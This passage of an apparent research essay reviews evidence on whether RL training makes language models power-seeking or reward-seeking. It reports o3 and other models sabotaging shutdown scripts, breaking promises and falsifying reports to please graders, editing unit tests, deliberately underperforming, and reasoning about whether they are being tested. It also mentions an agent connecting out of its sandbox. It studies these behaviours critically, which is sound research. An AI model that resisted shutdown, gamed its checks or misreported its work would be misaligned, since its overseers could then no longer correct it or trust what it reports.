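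Suppose an agent gets a one-time reward of 8 for shutting down, or it can stay forever in one of three states worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 per visit. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying in a state forever is worth 10 times its reward per visit, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The best state is therefore worth 5 in total, so the agent shuts down. If the 8 is swapped with any of the other three rewards, staying on is worth 80 and the agent avoids shutdown. Three of these four possible goals therefore favour staying on, and all four fit the training record equally well.

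Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorem implies that, with n recurrent states and a high enough γ, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is 75% for three states and about 99% for a hundred.

For a model trained only on math, the compatible set is enormous. It includes every attitude to passwords, servers or shutdown, because training never visited a state that contained any of them. Krakovna and Kramar thus make precise the claim that a math record without instrumental behaviour does not show whether the model is disposed to it.

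The training record can't be the source of the 99% figure. Goals that favour shutdown and goals that avoid it predict the same behaviour in training, so the ratio of their likelihoods is exactly 1. The figure comes entirely from the prior, which assumes that training picks a goal at random from those compatible with it. *The Veto Variable (2026)* makes a related criticism, that the result replaces an idealisation about optimality with one about compatibility with training.

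A random pick is implausible for a language model, because the text about servers, passwords and shutdown that it was trained on before reinforcement learning probably affects how it acts when it encounters them. That text could make the model more or less likely to resist shutdown, but either way the model already has tendencies when reinforcement learning begins. The objection that Thorstad calls designer neutrality also applies here, since the theorem accounts for the developer's choices only in the training states.

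Krakovna and Kramar list these simplifications and ask for work that relaxes them. Besides the random pick, they assume that the agent learns a goal, that it cares a lot about the distant future, and that it cannot reach any training state from the new situation. An assistant that still gets math questions after its release doesn't fit the last assumption.

### Long tasks, and the chess comparison

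Other researchers expect power-seeking to come only from training on long tasks. In one version of the argument, reinforcement learning gradually replaces the imitation learned from text prediction with attention to outcomes. The extent of the shift depends on reinforcement learning's share of computing power, the length of the tasks, and how much general problem-solving they need. The early signs would be mild, such as a model that resists distraction mid-task or begins a job by logging in to a server it will need.

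This view predicts that training on math and puzzles will produce no instrumental behaviour, so a record without any is not evidence against it. Its defenders may keep moving the threshold as tasks get longer, which they could avoid by committing in advance to a task length and a take rate. A practical objection is that feedback arriving a year or more apart would make training impossibly slow and expensive, and that systems trained on more frequent feedback would become powerful first.

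That objection came up in an online debate about OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. One participant ranked training methods by how often they give feedback. Training on human preferences, which grades every short reply, was at one end, and the participant said it produced almost no instrumental behaviour. Chess, which gives one result per game, was at the other end and was said to produce plenty, with o1 a step towards chess. The other participant replied that chess programs had been superhuman for many years, yet chess gives them very little incentive for the worrying kind of instrumental behaviour.

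The reply was that a chess program wins material and protects its king because this helps it to win, but its moves cannot affect anything off the board, whereas a language model's outputs reach much further. The sceptical participant accepted that chess was an extreme case and that more realistic training would probably produce instrumental behaviour, at least locally, but still doubted that it would lead to AI systems taking control from humanity. One reason was that developers have a commercial interest in models that stay within limits, since a model that accumulates power instead of doing its task is less useful.

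Every chess game offers many opportunities for instrumental behaviour on the board, and programs trained only to win do take them. This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning produces instrumental behaviour where the environment has room for it and rewards it. Chess programs have no such opportunities outside the game, so the fact that none has tried to acquire money in decades does not change the odds in the calculation above. The comparison with chess does refute the cruder idea that great skill at reaching a goal is dangerous in any setting.

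### Has the theory failed?

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) thinks the instrumental convergence thesis has deeper problems than a lack of opportunities for the behaviour to appear. Arepo disclaims expertise and estimates having spent 200 to 300 hours on recent technical work. Arepo considers the thesis one of many sweeping predictions that people made before there was any evidence, and says such predictions have rarely come true. Arepo also finds its definition so unclear that the thesis may not have predicted anything, and suspects that nobody can fix the definition. Even on the most generous reading Arepo can find, Arepo thinks the thesis describes AI behaviour much worse than a good high-level model should. Arepo wants a more grounded framework to replace it, and worries that scenarios built on the thesis have misdirected effort and may even encourage warlike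 and nationalist sentiment.

The charge that the thesis is vague is in some tension with the charge that it has failed. If it is too vague to imply any probability for a clean training record, such a record can't be evidence against it. Arepo half acknowledges this by judging only the best interpretation of the thesis, but the verdict then depends on which interpretation that is. The models of the last few years count seriously against "capable trained systems will seek power", but math training never tested "systems with goals will tend to take useful opportunities that they notice".

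The conditional version of the claim predates the disappointing training record, so it was not invented to explain that record away. The theorem that Turner and colleagues published in 2019, about five years before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had a name, already required a structure that a math problem with one answer lacks. This defence is weaker for people who gave broader warnings.

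Arepo's point about the poor history of such predictions is a reason to start with a low probability for D. Someone who accepts it might start at 5% instead of 50%, and would still be at 5% after a million divisor questions.

### Why Anthropic's record looks good

Anthropic has to make this kind of inference about its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that known misalignment does little expected harm and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice.

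The argument rests on more than good behaviour. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This bears directly on hypothesis H, because a model that is bad at hiding can't hold back for long. Anthropic then gives four grounds for thinking it hasn't missed anything severe and pervasive: experience with its earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the details of how it trained these particular models, and its tests of their alignment. It considers such a miss "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground alone, and "very unlikely" on all four together.

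Four moderate grounds add up to a strong one only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that was unusually good at hiding could pass the alignment tests, and if earlier models had also been good at it, Anthropic's experience with them would be misleading too. Anthropic lists as limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger, and awareness of being tested more common, than it believes.

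On October 20, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

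The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had less access than METR had for its earlier review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the conclusions did not change while Anthropic reviewed the text.

If models have caused no catastrophe because they couldn't, the record is very weak evidence of whether they would if they could. They may have had almost no real opportunities to take catastrophic actions. Their inability also stops being reassuring when a more capable model arrives, and Anthropic itself warns that both capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

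Cotra complains that AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and wants both companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the evidence behind their conclusions. For a clean training record, the most useful additions would be how many opportunities for instrumental behaviour the model noticed, what it probably believed about who was watching, and what share of planted violations the search found.

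## Whether narrow training changes behaviour where opportunities exist

Math training might still change what a model does with a password, because the model uses the same weights for all its tasks. To find out, researchers have to compare the model's behaviour before and after the training, in a setting with opportunities for instrumental behaviour.

### Stated goals before verifiable rewards

Perez and colleagues found signs of instrumental tendencies in 2022, two years before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was named. For *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, they used language models to write large sets of test questions, and human checkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. Larger models more often expressed a wish in their answers to acquire resources and preserve their goals. Further training on human preferences made models more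 likely to say that they wanted to avoid being shut down.

These answers weren't instrumental actions, because a model can't keep itself running just by saying it would rather stay on. But they show that similar statements from a model trained on math needn't come from the math training.

### Comparing different models

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark, InstrumentalEval, to test whether reinforcement learning makes models more prone to instrumental behaviour. It compares models it classes as directly optimised by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1 series, with models trained on human feedback. The researchers expected more instrumental behaviour from the first group. In their early experiments, a model given the task of making money pursued self-replication.

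Even a large difference between reasoning models and ordinary chat models wouldn't show what reinforcement learning did, because the models also differ in size, pretraining data, safety training and how long they think before acting. Suppose reasoning models take 40% of the opportunities for instrumental behaviour in a benchmark and chat models take 20%. If the reasoning models took 45% before reinforcement learning, the training reduced the behaviour, even though their rate is still twice that of the chat models.

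The two labels also overlap. A later round of DeepSeek-R1's training, for example, used both checkable tasks and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1-Zero and its base model would be a fairer pair, since R1-Zero adds only reinforcement learning, but they may differ too much in skill to compare well.

### Selfishness learned in a prisoner's dilemma

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans compared a language model before and after training it to maximise its payoff in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Typically, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The model played against a cooperative opponent and learned to defect.

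Defecting is worthwhile only if the opponent tolerates it. Over ten rounds against a player that always cooperates, constant defection scores 50 points and constant cooperation scores 30. Against a player that cooperates first and then copies the model's last move, constant defection scores 14 and constant cooperation still scores 30. Training on the same game with the same algorithm could therefore have led the model to cooperate if it had faced a different opponent.

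Jiao and colleagues then gave the model three tests from outside its training. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Social Value Orientation measures how someone prefers to divide resources between themselves and another person. The Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire covers self-image and attitudes to rivals. The model was consistently more selfish and individualistic after reinforcement learning than before it.

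This is fairly good evidence that reward in one small text game can change behaviour in others. It is weaker evidence about training without opportunities, because the prisoner's dilemma gave the model a chance to exploit someone and rewarded it for doing so, while a problem about the divisors of 360 does neither. The model may also have learned something like "when there are points to divide, take as many as possible", which would carry over to the Dictator Game but would not apply to passwords. The change on the questionnaire is harder to explain this way, although a questionnaire again measures what a model says about itself.

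A run of the same length that rewarded cooperation would help show whether the payoffs caused the change, and one that rewarded correct arithmetic would test whether any narrow training has a similar effect. The three tests also don't offer the model power. For example, it can't use ten extra points from a Dictator Game for anything afterwards.

### How to measure reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is another trait that narrow training might spread. People often confuse it with reward hacking, but Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples of each without the other. A boat in a video game that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, even though it has no concept of reward. A language model that could fake a test result, but writes honest code because it decides a grader would probably catch the fake, is reward-seeking without having hacked anything.

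A reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that present a false claim about the grader as fact. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so the model can't copy a described response.

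Changing one belief was not enough. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favours list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a well-meaning model might adopt the grader's taste because it assumes that users share it.

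They therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and the users prefer ordinary loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when the users prefer them)

Suppose a model follows the grader in a share g of its attempts, follows the users in a share d, and ignores both in the rest. The attempts where it ignores both go the same way in the two copies and cancel out, so the gap is g − d. A gap of zero can therefore mean that the model ignores both parties or that it follows each equally often.

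To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different party, and checked whether the method could identify that party. It did so on all four kinds of coding test for the models trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The result was less clear for the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests, though less than the original model had.

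### Reward-seeking during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run that was part of training o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They used three harmless choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint for every combination of a style and a pair of parties, which made 36 models per checkpoint.

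Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoint. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to every authority. The increase was clearest on short Python problems and smaller on more realistic agentic coding, where it was uncertain for some pairs. This limits the finding, because agentic coding is closer to the settings where opportunities arise, although the increase may have been smaller there because the models recalled the invented documents less often.

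The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish the job without the tool. The documents taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which each checkpoint broke its promise.

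| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and by about 68 for the late one. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues chose because it was striking, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and reasoned that tests would probably decide its grade. It then made the promise and broke it by using the tool. In a second evaluation, where the model faces penalties unless it falsifies a regulatory report, the change in belief again had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

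The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, but it had done so about as often before it saw any documents. The rate fell to 9% when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below where it had started. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general.

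Højmark and colleagues seem right that o3 became more sensitive to its grader. They considered other explanations for the increase, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, and found none that accounted for it. But this is only one run of one model, and we can't tell from it which tasks were responsible. OpenAI hasn't published its mix of tasks, which may have included long ones with tools, so it is uncertain whether this counts as an effect of *narrow* training.

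### Two models that learned to cheat on tests

A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of training. Redwood Research had trained two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks with unit tests. Any solution that passed earned reward, and both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version, using the same documents and the choice between comprehensions and loops.

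On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests. If the models had learned only to edit tests, a belief about which loops the grader preferred should not have affected their behaviour, so they appear to have learned something more general about satisfying graders. Redwood had separately reported that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly, which fits the larger increase.

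These coding tasks were narrow in most respects, so this is reasonable evidence that tasks without opportunities to gain power can still change a model's disposition. But the change was towards reward-seeking, and it depended on a loophole, as in the games with planted flaws. A math checker that accepts only the right answer may have no such effect. The original gpt-oss-120b also already leaned substantially towards the grader, and we don't know what earlier training caused this.

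### No effect in Olmo 3

The open model Olmo 3 is better suited than o3 to studying what training on verifiable rewards does, because its developers have published checkpoints from before and after that training, along with unusually full documentation. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the contrastive-belief experiment on these checkpoints, but the effect did not replicate.

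The most mundane of several possible explanations is poor measurement. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model may mean only that the setup was poor. In the simple model above, Olmo 3 could have a gap near zero because it ignores its grader, ignores the documents, or gives the two parties equal weight. Asking it what the grader prefers would help show whether it had absorbed the documents, but models sometimes recall a claim when asked and still don't use it on a task.

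Another explanation is scale. A model can't act on beliefs about its grader unless it has a fairly good idea of what a grader is, and a stronger model with more reinforcement learning should have a better idea. o3's late checkpoint had learned to search for grading scripts. Olmo 3 may be at a stage that o3 passed through before its earliest tested checkpoint.

The mix of tasks may matter too. According to *OlmoRL / GRPO*, a summary of the training method, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 trained on about 100,000 prompts. Roughly 30,000 were instruction-following tasks, 30,000 were math, 23,000 were coding, and the rest were general chat. If varied training favours reward-seeking, as *Physics of RL* argues, four broad kinds of task might not be varied enough. But a language model judged some of the chat answers, and guessing the grader's preferences should increase reward more with a language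 model judge than with a math checker. In this respect, Olmo's training had more room for reward-seeking than training on math alone would.

Loopholes may be enough to increase reward-seeking without being necessary for it. The models that learned to edit tests changed a lot, but loopholes don't explain the o3 run well, because OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking in its training environments over the same period.

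A positive control would help decide between these explanations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a version of Olmo-7b that became misaligned on other tests as it learned to hack its rewards. If the contrastive method found a large gap in that model and none in the ordinary Olmo 3, the null result would be much more convincing. For now, the null result comes from one student project and conflicts with a larger study, but the project used a model whose training is far better known. The result should make people less confident that checkable tasks by themselves produce reward-seeking.

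### Thinking about tests and graders

Models can also start reasoning about their graders without trying to satisfy them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), tracks this reasoning through the same o3 run. *Metagaming* means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside a scenario's story, such as whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code. A model that metagames may ignore what it concludes about the grader, so metagaming alone isn't reward-seeking.

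During the run, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model had not trained on alignment environments, so training on other tasks changed its behaviour there. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero, although broader metagaming rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in the scenario about falsifying reports, metagaming became steadily more common while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

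The increase depended on incentives within the scenario. In one test, the instructions told the model that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would block its deployment. In this version, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased over the run. The increase disappeared when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment. The model apparently thought more about the evaluation when it had something to gain from doing badly.

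Olmo 3 allows a more precise comparison of training stages because its developers saved checkpoints at every stage. In *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, the model mentioned being evaluated in only about 1% of cases at the text-prediction stage. The rate rose substantially when the model learned to imitate example answers, fell sharply when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again when it was trained with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3.1, which differs from Olmo 3 only in having about three more weeks of this last stage, mentions being evaluated roughly twice as often.

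This is one of the cleaner results about transfer because the two models share the same starting point and training data. Training on verifiable rewards did change how Olmo talks about its situation on safety tests, so a complete lack of transfer can't explain why vigji's failed replication found no increase in reward-seeking. Training can evidently affect whether a model suspects a test without making it care more about the grade.

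*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the o3 work, also discusses Anthropic's evidence from inside its models. In about 5% of the training episodes sampled, a monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. The intervention is stronger evidence than the monitor because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. But some awareness of grading helps a model read instructions correctly, and neither result measures whose wishes the model follows when those wishes conflict.

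### A survey about upgrades

One scenario in OpenAI's metagaming study offers the model something like power. The model privately fills in a survey about possible upgrades, and its answers determine what it can do in a later deployment. It must then give a copy of its answers to an AI safety review board. The board will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking, so a model seeking the upgrades has a reason to falsify the copy.

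Over the o3 run, the model reasoned more about oversight in this scenario and considered a wider range of things the environment might reward. The rate of misaligned actions went up and down, with no significant net change. Of these studies, this is the closest to a before-and-after test of power-seeking, and it found no sign that the run increased power-seeking.

The result doesn't rule out an increase, because the misaligned rate was already high near the start and had less room to rise. The actions are also ambiguous. In one transcript, the model chose its answers because "we only care about grade for this conversation". It treated the review board as a puzzle to solve for a pass, and the upgrades don't seem to have influenced its choice much. Counting falsified copies as power-seeking would therefore misclassify this case.

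In a different scenario, where a high score would block deployment, o3's late checkpoint deliberately underperformed, or otherwise acted badly, in 1.7% of attempts. The version OpenAI released, after further training that included alignment training, did so in 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the behaviour seemed at least partly motivated by the consequences for deployment and capabilities, and that it persisted across many variations of the scenario. Some outside researchers instead attribute such underperformance to unclear instructions. Either way, the increase came after the capabilities run, so one can't attribute it directly to that run's rewards.

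Alignment training had very different effects in the report-falsifying scenario, where misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI says it is still working on ways to tell these two explanations apart.

### Shutdown in the middle of a math task

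Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested how models behave when a narrow task includes an opportunity to avoid shutdown. In the test, a model works through simple math problems on a computer where it can run commands. Partway through, it is told that requesting the next problem will trigger a script that shuts the computer down. The model can allow the shutdown or disable the script and continue working.

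In Palisade's first results, from May 2025, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 runs without that instruction. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish later extended the work to 13 models and more than 100,000 trials in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

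Palisade suggested that reinforcement learning on math and coding might reward models for getting round obstacles more than for following instructions. This is plausible, because a model that can work around a missing package or a broken file completes more tasks. Some models trained this way avoided shutdown in Palisade's experiments. But the experiments, like InstrumentalEval, tested finished models from different companies, so they don't establish that the training caused this behaviour.

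Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models were confused about priorities. The models had instructions both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be the main task. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting.

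This is a good explanation of the behaviour they examined, and it makes a drive for survival unlikely there. The behaviour can still be instrumental, since on Omohundro's argument we should expect a system with almost any task to avoid a shutdown that would leave the task unfinished. In practice, though, a model that gives way as soon as someone clarifies the priorities is much easier to control than one that doesn't. The explanation fits the later trials less well, because some models interfered despite a direct instruction, but Schlatter and colleagues also found that the strength, clarity and position of the instruction mattered a lot.

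o3 disabled the shutdown script about eleven times as often when one instruction was left out, so a test comparing a model before and after math training would have to use the same wording both times. It would also help to include runs with no problems left to solve, where staying on wouldn't help the model complete the task. If the model disabled the script in those runs too, confusion would be a much less plausible explanation.

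### Reward-seeking, selfishness and power-seeking

A model fixing the date-parsing bug might come across an administrator password that it doesn't need for the fix. If training has made the model more reward-seeking, its response depends on what it thinks the grader will reward. It may take the password to reach the tests, or it may leave the password alone and report it because it suspects an alignment evaluation. The large gap in o3's late checkpoint predicts that the model's behaviour will change with its beliefs about the grader, but not that it will collect passwords.

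If training has instead made the model more selfish in the way Jiao and colleagues measured, it will keep more of a sum that it could share. The sandbox has nobody to share with, so the finding is not a clear basis for predicting what the model will do with the password. Selfishness might make a model more willing to harm others in pursuit of power, but a person with no ambition can still keep the whole sum in a Dictator Game, and an agent can want power for generous reasons.

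A model that had become more power-seeking would take opportunities like this one more often, including when the password doesn't help with the task and no grader would reward taking it. None of the studies above compares how often models do this before and after training on math alone. The survey about upgrades comes closest, and it found no clear change.

One model can still fall into both categories. Someone who seeks promotion may work hard to please a manager, and a model could likewise please its grader to protect other goals or gain influence later. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* calls this instrumental reward-seeking and suggests that it gives the strongest reason to expect such models to be harder to correct through training. Redwood Research adds that several motives close to reward-seeking are about as plausible and carry different risks. The contrastive-belief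 method doesn't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means, because both do what they think the grader rewards. A model that wants reward as a means would reveal its other goals only in episodes where it believed oversight had ended, like the model that holds back while it expects to be caught.

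## How environments with tools, lasting state and other agents differ

Agentic environments can meet more of the four conditions for an opportunity than math problems can. Six features account for most of the difference.

| Feature | What it adds for the model | Condition it helps to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Longer episodes | Time to recover the cost of a detour | The effect lasts long enough to matter |
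| Persistent state | Effects that later steps or other agents encounter | The effect lasts long enough to matter |
| Budgets of money or computation | Something to save, spend or increase | The action widens later options |
| Other agents | Work, votes or sales that the model can't produce alone | The action widens later options |
| A possible shutdown | A loss of options that the model could prevent | The action widens later options |
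| Open network access | A way to affect other computers | The environment carries the action out |

None of these features guarantees that the model can find the action by exploring, because this also depends on the model's skill.

### Time, stock and money

Some opportunities are worth taking only in a longer episode. Suppose a model needs 20 steps to find an administrator password, which then saves it two steps on every later task. The password makes up for the 20 steps after ten tasks, so the search is worthwhile if the model will maintain the same server for a hundred tasks, but not if it has only one bug to fix.

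The benchmark *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has a language model run a simulated vending-machine business over hundreds of messages. The model orders stock, writes emails and pays fees, and its early decisions affect what it can do later. In one failed run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock its machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist, and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model emailed a complaint about them. Closing the business gave up future options, the opposite of what instrumental convergence would suggest, but the model was so confused that its choice is poor evidence of any disposition.

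*AutoVend* (2026), also a benchmark, uses a network of machines. Stock in a shared warehouse is useless until someone puts it on a machine's shelves, and every restocking visit costs money. Of the five language models tested, four did worse than a simple rule-based program for managing stock. A model that struggles to keep its shelves full may not notice subtler ways to improve its position, so its failure to use them would be weak evidence of restraint.

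Earning money in a business simulation is also ambiguous evidence of instrumental behaviour, because earning it is the task. A clearer test would offer the model something the business doesn't need, such as the password to a competitor's account.

### Starting other agents

Developers do train models to use extra computation. Kimi K2.5 learned to divide a task among *sub-agents*, other model instances that each handle one part. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward for the model in charge, based on the developer's public description:

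r_orch = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The term r_perf is the task outcome, r_parallel rewards a real gain in speed over doing the steps one after another, and r_finish rewards every sub-agent completing its work. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero over training. At first the extra terms encourage the model to try parallel work, and removing them later keeps it from starting needless sub-agents to collect the bonus.

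Suppose both weights are 0.1 early in training, and all four attempts at a hard question fail. With a right-or-wrong reward alone, GRPO would get no training signal from this group. With the extra terms, an attempt that ran its sub-agents efficiently could receive 0.2 while an attempt without sub-agents received 0. Training would reinforce the use of sub-agents even though they hadn't helped with the answer. Once the weights reach zero, a leftover habit of starting too many sub-agents would lower the reward only if it made the answers worse, so training might not remove it.

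Creating sub-agents is closer to acquiring a resource than reasoning for longer is, because the model takes an action to get more computing power. But the developer openly provides that action, and the r_finish reward is given when sub-agents finish, which is the opposite of rewarding the model for keeping them.

*SwarmBench* (2026) tests models in the same managing role. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but it gained no more speed from them than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. This is consistent with some of the early habit having survived. However, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 also ran unusually many, so the pattern may be unrelated to Kimi's particular rewards.

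*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a main agent and its sub-agents together on research tasks. The researchers measure speed but don't reward it. If the main agent takes five steps and four sub-agents each take ten in parallel, the team does 45 steps of work in the time of 15, an ideal speedup of three. The reward depends only on the final outcome, and each sub-agent's share of the credit depends on how much its report contributed. This gives sub-agents an incentive to write reports the main agent will use. Usually that means doing good research, but a sub-agent could also learn to make a weak report look convincing.

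### Shutdown and network access

The best-known environments in which a model can avoid shutdown are tests, such as Palisade's math task with the shutdown script. Training in such an environment would be risky if the reward depended only on finishing the task. A model that disabled the script would finish more problems and earn more reward, so training would favour resistance to shutdown.

Some kinds of network access let a model do much more than others. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes several systems that train a model to use a search tool. In one, s3, the reward is how much better another model answers with the retrieved documents than with the results of a basic search. A search tool runs queries and returns text, but it doesn't let the model rent a server or copy a file to another machine.

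Even a search tool can create new ways to cheat. The survey describes a two-stage system that first rewarded a search agent for answering correctly itself. The agent came to prefer shallow documents with an answer it could easily copy. This flaw changed what the agent looked for but didn't give it wider access. The second stage rewarded the agent when a separate, fixed model could answer from the documents the agent had found.

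With an open network connection, a model's commands can affect computers outside the task. Anthropic avoids training tasks that act on the real world, but a sandbox can have an unintended way out. For example, an agent called ROME opened a connection to an outside machine during training.

### Games in which power helps

MACHIAVELLI, released by Pan and colleagues in 2023, was an early attempt to measure what happens when agents train in worlds that contain money and influence. It consists of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes. Each choice is labelled for behaviour such as deception, killing and power-seeking. An agent's power score is the sum of its physical power, money, social influence and influence over other characters' well-being during a playthrough.

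Pan and colleagues found that agents trained on reward scored higher on power-seeking, and *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for ten of the games. The researchers trained a separate agent for each game, using a small network that estimates the future reward from each choice. They scaled the scores so that an agent choosing at random got 100 for power. The trained agents averaged 164, with 151 for money and 167 for social influence. They also earned about 30 points in the games, compared with 12 for random play.

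This is direct evidence that training on reward can make agents pursue more power in an environment where power helps. It is weaker evidence about motives, because the trained agents also scored higher on trespassing, killing and every other kind of violation measured. The scores add up over a playthrough, so an agent that survives longer or does more may score higher on everything. The trained agents were also far simpler than a language model. The language model in the study, the old Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, played hardly better than chance and had a power score of 101.

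### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Language models can also learn from competition for an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two messages for each item, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, chose between them. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

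The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate the winning messages and the reasoning that led to them. The other also taught it to predict what the audience thought of each message. Imitating winners selects traits in a similar way to GRPO, though the two are not quite the same. Traits that appear more often in winning messages become more common in the model's output.

The table gives results for the method that included the audience's thoughts. The win rate is against the same model before training. The last two columns give the share of messages that another model, GPT-4o, flagged as misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

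| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Five of the six rates rose, though some of the changes are small in absolute terms. Each task had 1,024 test items, so if each item got one message, Llama's increase in misleading sales pitches is about three messages. Qwen's increase on social media is more convincing, from about 17 messages to 49. One post written after this kind of training changed the number of people killed in a bombing from 78 to 80.

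Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter while its posts became more popular. So competition for attention doesn't always reward falsehood, and the effect may depend on what a model already does well. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gains in persuasion extended beyond simulated people.

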